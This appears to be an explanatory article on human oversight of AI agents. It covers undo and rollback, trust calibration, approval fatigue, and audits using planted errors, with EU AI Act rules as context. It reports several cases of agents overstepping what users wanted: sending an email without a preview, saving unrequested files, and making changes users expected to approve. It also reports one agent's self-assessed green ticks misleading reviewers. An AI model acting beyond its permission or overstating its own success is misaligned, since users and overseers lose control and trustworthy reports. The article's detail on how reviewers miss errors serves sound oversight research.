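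A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. The agent interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded on 99% and 98% of tasks respectively. Codex also averaged 0.4 interruptions. These counts include only requests that held up the agent, not the user's review of the staged changes at the end. Whether YoloFS saves attention overall depends on how long that review takes.

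The shop could use the same arrangement for its price list and product descriptions. It wouldn't work for refunds, because a refund that exists only in a separate data store hasn't been paid. Staging refunds would mean holding them in a queue for the owner to approve.

### Undoing what the agent remembers

Restoring a file doesn't reset the agent's memory. If the assistant saved a note that teapots cost $23, it may keep quoting that price after the owner has corrected the price list.

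Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, built a system that decides when an agent should reverse its own work, how far back to go, and what to remember. A second model reviews the work at intervals or whenever the agent requests it. If the attempt is failing, the system looks for the latest snapshot that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, because going back further would discard good work. It then restores both the environment and the agent's working history to that point.

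The system stores some knowledge from the abandoned attempt in a separate memory. It may keep "the courier doesn't deliver on Sundays", which is still true, but should drop "the courier is booked", which the rollback has made false. On three sets of long simulated tasks, this method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods. Simulations can be rewound completely, but a real courier company would keep the booking until someone cancelled it.

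Little research on AI agents covers rolling back what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 include three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Undoing an outside effect is the rarest of the three, so fewer than 27 could help with a wrong payment.

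Deleting a memory can also be incomplete. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted note can remain in a summary the software wrote earlier. To remove the $23 price completely, the owner's software would need to record which summaries and replies it had based on the note. With that record, it could also list the customers who received the wrong price.

### What no undo reaches

Some of those customers may have bought a teapot between ten o'clock and noon. Correcting the list doesn't change their orders. The owner can honour the lower price and lose $9 on each teapot, or cancel the orders and apologise. Both are ways of compensating for the error, and she needs to find the orders before she can do either.

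Disclosure is even harder to undo. Deleting a sent message removes only the shop's copy. If the assistant leaks the password to the payment account, the owner can change the password to prevent further use, but can't retrieve whatever someone has already copied from the account. Even if a correction reaches everyone who read a false message, it may not reverse what they did because of it.

How much of an agent's work is irreversible depends on the job. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. Nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, where people can usually go back to an earlier version. The shop's assistant takes 1,000 actions a week, including sending 250 replies, so by the same standard at least a quarter of its work is irreversible, and the owner should not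 be reassured by the 0.8% figure.

### Does easy undo make people careless?

Ben Shneiderman argued for reversible actions because they encourage people to explore. Feeling safe to explore could also lead people to check less. In the interviews for Waypoint, the structured plan mode, some developers said they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, partly because they could reverse the work. One Magentic-UI participant felt confident letting several tasks run unwatched because "a lot of safeguards" seemed to be in place. The same participant noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway.

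These remarks don't show that undo caused the carelessness, because none of these studies made undo easier for some people than for others and compared how carefully each group checked. The Claude Code records suggest a milder effect, since experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted more often.

Checking less is reasonable if undo really does limit the loss. Suppose a wrong price costs the shop $80 if nobody corrects it in time and $1 if the owner does. Let *u* be the share of wrong prices that she notices and reverses in time. The average loss per error is then

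(1 − *u*) × $80 + *u* × $1.

If she believes that *u* is 95%, she expects to lose $4.95 per error. With the earlier figures (2% of actions wrong, a reviewer who catches 90% of them, and 25 cents per check), checking a price in advance would save about 9 cents, less than the check costs, so she sensibly skips it. If *u* is really 50%, the average loss per error is $40.50 and each check would save 73 cents, so skipping the checks loses her money without her noticing. On these figures, advance checks are worth their cost unless she reverses more than about 84% of errors in time.

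An undo button makes an error easier to reverse but doesn't help her notice it. A notice that lists each changed price, with the old value beside the new one, would help with both. She could also go through the last few months' pricing mistakes and count how many she reversed before a customer bought at the wrong price. Her record will look better than it is, because the count leaves out mistakes nobody has found yet.

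## What the controls do to users' trust

An undo button can make the shop's owner more willing to rely on the assistant, even if she reverses few mistakes with it. Previews, approvals and editing can do the same. A designer therefore needs to know whether a control helps her judge how reliable the assistant is or only makes her trust it more.

Studies of trust measure different things, often under the same name. Stated trust is how much people say they trust a system, and actual use is how often they accept what it proposes. Lee and See set calibration as the aim for designers, which depends on whether people rely on the system when it is right and reject its proposals when it is wrong.

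Suppose the assistant proposes refunds for 100 damaged parcels, a difficult kind of claim, and gets 60 of them right. A designer then adds a button that lets the owner change any refund by up to $1. These results are invented:

| Measure | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 5) | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Proposals she accepts | 55 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct proposals she accepts | 45 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
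| Wrong proposals she refuses | 30 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Right decisions in total | 75 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The owner trusts the assistant more and uses it more, so the button would look like a success in both a customer survey and a usage log. But she now accepts 36 wrong refunds instead of 10.

### Forecasts that people can adjust

The best-known experiments on control and trust concern algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than a person would. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. Participants knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions.

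Before they began, most participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule any 10 of the 20.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed to adjust the model's forecasts. When the forecasts were fixed, 47% chose to use the model. When people could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% did, compared with 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2. In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it.

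In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who hadn't, whether or not their adjustments were limited. Afterwards, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the people who had started with fixed forecasts. That difference may have another cause, because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so hadn't seen how inaccurate their own could be.

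The limit did improve accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). People who could change it freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5.

### Later replications

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues repeated the test in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (2021), with 157 German students who forecast share prices. Of the students who could not adjust the algorithm, 44% used it, compared with 69% of those who could change its forecasts by up to €5. A third group could instead choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% of them used it. With about 50 students in each group, the rise from 44% to 58% could be due to chance.

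In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the student forecasts to 292 people in Switzerland, who chose either the model or another person as their source. Participants knew that both were equally accurate on average. They picked the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecast and 73% when they could adjust it. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted when they could make adjustments (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

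But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants changed forecasts with large errors less often, and by less, than forecasts with small errors. The invented table shows the same pattern of more use, more confidence and worse decisions. Participants received no feedback during the experiment, so they could not find out that their corrections were doing harm.

Not every study finds that control increases use, or that people are averse to algorithms in the first place. In the preregistered experiment in *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, people favoured the algorithm's advice, and putting a human in the loop didn't make them rely on it more. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller tested 87 people on a series of forecasts and found no sign of aversion immediately after the algorithm gave bad advice. Aversion seems to be strongest when people choose between an algorithm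 and their own judgement.

### Useful control or a feeling of control

Dietvorst and colleagues see the adjustments as a remedy for people's rejection of good models, which they attribute to the expectation that a model will make errors its users can't correct. Giving people a little control addresses that objection, and they end up with better forecasts than they would have made alone, even if their changes make the model's forecasts slightly worse.

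A less flattering explanation is that the adjustments mainly give people a feeling of control. A person who can move a forecast by two percentiles can do little about a model that is off by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose to use the model under that limit as under the larger ones. They didn't even use all the control they had, moving the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to make small changes raised the share of people who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, about the same increase as for an algorithm.

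Both explanations can be true, and the consequences depend on whether the tool is better than its user. If a share *u* of people use a model with average error *m*, and the rest rely on their own judgement with average error *h*, the average error overall is

*u* × *m* + (1 − *u*) × *h*.

In the third experiment, *m* was 18.2 and *h* was 24.5. With those figures, an adjustment button that raises *u* from 47% to 70% lowers the average error from 21.5 to 20.1. If the two figures were swapped, so that the model was worse than the people, the same button would raise the average error from 21.2 to 22.6. Users can't tell from the button which situation they are in.

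Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits on changes may not help when the user has information that the algorithm lacks, as the shop's owner often does. If she knows that a $40 refund should be $14, a button that lets her change it by only $1 may reassure her, but it doesn't let her correct the refund.

### Trust in what an agent does without asking

Unlike a forecast, which does nothing until someone uses it, an agent can act before its user has seen the result. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied how this affects trust. Twenty students each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can send emails, edit files and run commands. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

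| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

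The students trusted the agent least with the email, and wanted it to ask first far more than for any other task. They rated the assignment check much like the easy tasks, although it had the highest stakes. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversible actions that other people could see reduced trust, and that high stakes alone did not.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of irreversibility. For the assignment, the agent only reported which file was the final version, and the student could verify this before submitting. The email reached another person and also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the distrust may reflect the agent's weaker work. Pochampally and colleagues accept that separating these causes would require an experiment that varies them independently.

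All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", when a user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent hadn't acted without permission. It also appeared in the planning task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for. The researchers inferred the regret from written comments on a form, and they had invited complaints by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task.

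These results come from a narrow sample of 20 computer science undergraduates at one American university, who all did the tasks in the same order. They used only one agent, in a version that sends emails without showing them to the user first, so they were partly reacting to that design. The documents were fake and the email went to a test account, and the students might have been more cautious if the consequences had been real. The ratings show that the students wanted the agent to ask them, but they don't measure whether the students would have caught a bad email if it had.

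An agent can lose a user's trust by going further than the user wanted, for example by making a change the user expected to approve, even if the work is correct. In a study of 30 people (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026, in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*), trust fell sharply after one such step and didn't necessarily recover when the agent returned to doing what users wanted. AI models that rated trust in simulated conversations mostly missed this. Their ratings followed how well the agent did the work, so a developer who uses an AI model to estimate users' trust could overlook the problem.

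A single trust score therefore mixes judgements about whether the agent does good work and whether it stays within its limits. If the shop's assistant sends an excellent reply that the owner wanted to see first, she has good reason to trust it less to stay within its limits, but not to think less of its writing.

### A display that increased false confidence

Many agents show a record of their steps so that users can check the result, but these records are long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make the record easier to check in Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing prototype. Their display listed each requirement of the task and marked it with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions and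 linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots.

Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary record for four and the new display for the other four. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| Result | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
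| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting two correct answers. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

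The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt might lead them to look again. With the new display, they felt equally sure in both cases, so they no longer had that reason to recheck a wrong answer. There were only 11 missed errors per display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

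Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks led users to trust the agent too much. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so one appeared even when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement. One participant said the tick made the agent seem "100% confident".

A convincing account of the process can also mislead users. In an earlier study with 12 other people, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks weren't balanced between the two. Plans pose the same risk. Participants in He and colleagues' study trusted plausible plans that had flaws, and Waypoint made developers more willing to proceed, with no measured gain in their understanding.

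### Trust over months of use

These experiments lasted about an hour, but the shop's owner may use her assistant for years. Records of real use cover longer periods but are harder to interpret.

Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often than new users do, according to Anthropic's usage records. Growing trust is only one possible reason for the rise in automatic approval. The product then required manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from users finding a setting they had wanted from the start. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would leave them out of the experienced group. Anthropic adds that code is unusually easy to test, so people who delegate other kinds of work may be slower to stop approving each action.

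Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is reasonable if the agent succeeds more often, but an AI model judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figures don't show how many of the remaining failures the staff noticed.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, 400 reviewers approved more AI-written code as they gained experience and wrote fewer comments on it. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comments generally declined most among the reviewers who became more approving. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

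The study favors habit over learning as the explanation, arguing that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But reviewers comment mainly when they find problems, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, which weakens the argument. The study also reports that approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, but for any one person the two increase together and are hard to separate. Reviews also arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, but most of that time may be waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The study acknowledges that it has no direct measure of code quality.

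Reviewers' stated trust in AI-written code may change less than their approval of it. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that they started with much less trust in AI-written changes than in human ones. Those who had reviewed more AI-written code reported only a slightly smaller gap, and the difference could be due to chance. These were different people from the 400 whose reviews became more approving, but the contrast is a reason not to infer trust from approvals.

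### Learning or fatigue?

A rising approval rate can have several causes. In the symbols used earlier for errors (*p*), false refusals (*f*) and the catch rate (*d*), the approval rate is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × (1 − *d*).

In this invented example, a reviewer approves 68% of actions at first and 74% later. Each of the last three rows would produce that rise.

| Situation | Actions that are wrong (*p*) | Correct actions refused (*f*) | Catch rate (*d*) | Approval rate | Wrong actions approved per 100 |
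|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 80% | 68% | 4 |
| The agent improves | 10% | 20% | 80% | 74% | 2 |
| The reviewer learns to recognise good work | 20% | 12.5% | 80% | 74% | 4 |
| The reviewer pays less attention | 20% | 20% | 50% | 74% | 10 |

The approval log looks the same in all three cases, but the number of mistakes that get through ranges from 2 to 10. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out which actions were wrong, including approved ones. An independent check of a random sample would give all three rates. If the catch rate stays level while false refusals fall, the reviewer has become better at telling mistakes from correct actions. If the catch rate falls, she has become less careful or the mistakes have become harder to spot.

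Comparing reviewers on equally difficult errors would rule out that last possibility. Anthropic came close to such a comparison by planting dangerous commands among ordinary prompts, so the experimenters knew the right answer. Testers caught fewer of these commands late in a session, which looks more like fatigue than learning, but each tester saw only one. A stronger test would give the same people comparable errors early, late and after a break. Their performance should recover after the break if they were tired, but not if they had learned a bad habit.

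### Keeping trust accurate

A designer can start by showing the assistant's past errors separately for each job. An owner learns more from "We checked 150 refunds in full and 3 were wrong" than from an overall score, because the statement covers one job and includes the number of cases.

Showing the owner the assistant's errors could also drive her away from it, even if it is useful. Dietvorst and colleagues found in earlier work that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm do better. The owner's error rate on similar refunds would give her a fairer comparison, although it might not fully overcome this reaction. To measure that rate, she would need to decide some refunds before seeing the assistant's proposals, because wrong proposals can change people's answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found this effect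 in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which volunteers judged fictional defendants with the help of a supposed AI system.

The assistant should also show, before it acts, whether the owner can undo the action. A draft could be labeled "Not sent", with a button beneath it that reads "Send to Ana Ruiz. You cannot recall this email." The label should come from the software's list of reversible actions, not from the model. Pochampally and colleagues propose a similar display with a running list of side effects, such as new files. Fifteen of their 20 participants asked for better previews, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether the display makes users' trust more accurate.

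The software could show a green tick beside "Refund matches the returned items" only if it has compared the payment with the returns log. If the assistant has only reported that the amounts match, the display should read "Assistant's claim, not checked" and link to the log. A button that lets the owner adjust a refund should allow a change large enough to correct the errors she is likely to find. If it can't, the screen should show that limit and let her refuse the refund.

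## Checking that the oversight works

The shop's owner can learn how many of the assistant's mistakes get past a reviewer by having someone else recheck old decisions. But real mistakes are rare, and at one wrong refund a week, she would need 40 weeks to collect 40. She can get an answer sooner by planting known errors among the real requests and counting how many the reviewer stops.

The approval rate can't replace this count, because a perfect reviewer would approve 49 of the shop's 50 weekly refunds, only one fewer than a reviewer who approves everything. Demanding more refusals doesn't help either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, some of which warn that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as fully automated. An employee could satisfy such a rule by refusing a few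 customers who deserved their money.

### How airports plant errors

Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these fake threats, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the monitoring, and as soon as they raised an alarm, the system showed whether the threat was fake. If it was, they had to inspect the bag again with the fake threat removed.

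The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79% of the items in these covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake threats. Those who did well on the fakes also tended to do well in the covert tests, so the fakes were useful for comparing screeners, but the scores overstated how many real threats they would find. The shop should likewise expect scores on planted refunds to help it compare people but to overstate how many real problems they would catch.

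### An audit for the shop

The owner can't surprise herself with errors she planted, so suppose that she has hired an employee to approve refunds. (If she works alone, her accountant could prepare the errors.) The audit could go as follows:

1. Copy some old, correct refund requests and change one detail in each, so that the employee ought to refuse it. Have two people judge each request separately, and drop any on which they disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky.
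2. Make the requests harmless. The payment software blocks everything on a list of planted requests, whatever the employee answers, and sends no emails about them. The owner first tries the block on a one-cent refund to her own card. The study of 1,053 testers took the same precaution, since the planted commands could never run.
3. Mix the planted requests with real ones at random times. The employee knows that audits happen, but not when.
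4. Record each answer, how long it took, the time of day and whether the employee opened the order record.
5. Reveal each planted error after the decision, and keep it out of the shop's accounts.
6. Have someone else judge the real requests from the same weeks, to find correct refunds that the employee refused.

Audits often omit the last step. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because the airport's system counted them together with bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

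The planted errors should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Human reviewers may differ, but the shop could test whether its own reviewers notice missing information by planting a refund request that has no record of a returned parcel. The owner could also hide an old complaint among the archived messages and see whether the employee finds it during a routine check.

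She also has to decide how many errors to plant each week. People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became more reluctant to report a target, although they could still tell targets from other items about as well. At the airport's rate, the shop would plant three errors every two weeks and take about 27 weeks to reach 40. Planting ten a week would take four weeks, but about 18% of requests would then be wrong, and the employee would probably be more alert than usual.

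Planting errors can itself improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added extra ones and pointed them out afterwards. In a second experiment, the benefit was largest for the kind of target the researchers added most often, so planting duplicate refunds might do little to help people detect wrong amounts. There may also be better ways to use the effort, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen.

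In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, people were more reluctant to report a target when they learned after every case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was wrong. The software should reveal planted errors, but it doesn't need to tell the employee that each ordinary approval was correct.

### Working out the catch rate

Suppose the employee catches 30 of 40 planted errors, a catch rate of 75%. Another 40 could easily give a different result. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the range. For a measured rate *d*, *n* planted errors and *z* = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its limits are

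(*d* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 30 out of 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The table applies this range to the shop, which makes one wrong refund a week and loses $80 on each.

| Catch rate | Wrong refunds paid per year | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21 | $1,664 |
| 75% | 13 | $1,040 |
| 86% | 7 | $582 |

These figures assume that real errors resemble the planted ones. The owner can learn more by separating the results by type, as in this invented example:

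| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong customer | 10 of 10 |
| Second refund for the same order | 9 of 10 |
| Refund after the return deadline | 7 of 10 |
| Full refund for a partial return | 4 of 10 |

If 70% of the real errors are partial returns and the other types make up 10% each, the employee catches only 54% of the real errors, and about 24 wrong refunds a year get through instead of 13.

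The interval also assumes that the results are independent. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, the planted-defect result no longer held after a correction for related cases. If the owner makes *m* planted errors from each old order, and results from the same order have a correlation of *ρ*, her *n* errors provide only as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With four errors from each of ten orders and a correlation of 0.3, her 40 errors provide as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 54% and 89%.

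Forty errors are too few for ranking employees. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

On the airport's figures, 40 fake threats (*k* = 0.4) would give a reliability of about 0.48, so more than half of the variation in scores would be noise. Testing experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job.

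### Timing and the working day

The log from the fourth step can help explain the misses. Lijo had an AI model check figures in drafts that contained one planted error or none. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one line and all of them when it could look up nine. It missed errors only on lines it hadn't checked. If the employee approves wrong refunds without opening the order record, the owner should show the record in the prompt. If the employee opens it and still approves them, the record may be unclear or the employee may need training.

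Attention can decline quickly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. The EU limits their time at the X-ray screen to 20 minutes, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. The shop should therefore record how long it has been since the employee's last break, as well as the time of day.

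If the employee catches 17 of 20 planted errors in the morning and 13 of 20 in the evening, the difference is too small to blame on tiredness. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if time of day made no difference. The owner would need several months of results, with equally difficult errors at both times of day, before she could draw a conclusion.

### When to change the design

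Suppose the employee also refused 6 of 196 correct refunds, or about 3%. If each false refusal costs $10 and each check costs 25 cents, reviewing refunds saves money when the catch rate is above 34%. The catch rates of 75% in the audit and 54% for real errors are both higher than this, so the owner should keep reviewing refunds.

She may still want better oversight. If she will accept at most ten wrong refunds a year, she needs a catch rate of about 81%. The audit's interval includes that figure, so the audit can't show whether the employee meets the target. She could first address the obvious weakness by adding the returned items to the approval prompt, instead of planting another 100 errors to measure the catch rate more precisely. If the employee then caught nine out of ten partial returns, the catch rate for real errors would rise to 89%, and only about six wrong refunds a year would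 get through. She should check the new design with fresh errors, because the employee has seen the old ones.

If the catch rate is low because the employee sees too many requests, the owner should send fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that, beyond some point, more requests make the whole system less safe because of approval fatigue. For example, an employee who reviews 50 refunds a week and catches 75% of the errors prevents an average weekly loss of $60. If the owner also sends all the replies and archived messages for approval, the employee reviews 1,000 requests a week, and if the catch rate falls to 20%, the average loss prevented drops to about $27.

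If the entire interval lies below the break-even rate, the check costs more than it saves. A cap on refunds or an automatic comparison with the returns log would be a better use of the money.

### Rehearsing recovery from a backup

A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete or unreadable. The owner should try restoring a real backup on a separate copy of the shop's systems, so that a mistake can't overwrite live records. First, a colleague deletes 20 messages and changes five prices in the copy. Someone who didn't write the recovery instructions should then follow them without help from the assistant. The owner measures how long it takes to notice and repair the damage, and how many of the 25 changes remain afterward.

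*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends measuring the outside effects that remain after a restoration, and what they cost. Suppose that at 3 p.m. the shop restores a backup made at 2 a.m., and that 27 replies and five refunds have gone out in between. The restored records won't include them, so the assistant might answer those customers and pay those refunds again. The rehearsal should therefore include checking the restored records against the payment log and sent mail before anyone reconnects the assistant.

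### What oversight requires of the person

An audit measures how well someone catches errors, but a low score can have several causes. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for a person to be effective at reducing a system's risks:

- Causal power: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives only the appearance of this power.
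- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving fair weight to other people's interests.

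The table applies the conditions to the four controls.

| Condition | Test | Preview | Edit | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A bad result can delay the launch | Nothing starts until the person accepts the plan | The person can make a change large enough to correct the error | The person has the authority to reverse the action in time |
| Epistemic access | The cases resemble real work | The plan shows amounts and assumptions | The order record is beside the draft | The person knows what changed and what undoing it would erase |
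| Self-control | There is time to study the failures | The person can put off a decision when the shop is busy | The person is alert enough to read every line | The person can stop the assistant without panicking |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to find faults, even in a product they chose | The person cares more about a correct plan than a quick start | The person checks facts as well as tone | The person is willing to admit a mistake to a customer |

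The conditions help explain audit results. If the software would have paid a request even after the employee refused it, the employee lacks causal power. Missed partial returns suggest a lack of information, and a decline in performance late in a shift suggests a problem with self-control. Intentions are harder to observe, but the owner can look for incentives that work against careful review, such as a bonus for speed. Sterz and colleagues give the less obvious example of requiring people to write a report each time they overrule a system, which may lead them to stop overruling it.

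Job design can help meet several conditions at once. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the conditions to work that people find meaningful and stimulating, and that gives them autonomy and a chance to master it. For example, the shop's employee could unpack the returned parcels as well as approve the refunds, which would vary the day and let them see for themselves what came back.

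Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because it depends on the task. For refunds, the owner can decide what is enough by setting a target catch rate.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of this rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. The rule would probably not cover an assistant that answers a small shop's mail.

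The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

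- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

Testing and previewing can help meet the first and third requirements, and editing and undoing can help meet the fourth. For the shop's refunds, a safe state would be the pause between two customers.

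For systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The article doesn't define effective oversight or set a minimum catch rate. Sterz and colleagues criticise it for mixing a specific item, the stop button, with vague ones, and for requiring people to understand the system's output but not mentioning its input. The requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were explicitly told to verify the system's output.

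The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and is in force. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include hiring. They will apply to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

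The European standards that should turn Article 14's general terms into concrete procedures are still in development. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, already offers a guide to the article, the *Human oversight guideline*. Sterz and colleagues point out that following the standards creates only a presumption of compliance, so a court may still have to decide whether a company's oversight was effective.

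### Can required oversight do harm?

Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. American judges, for example, often overrule risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favor release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

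Green's main example is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court had doubts about a risk score called COMPAS, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the court's doubts about its quality still matter.

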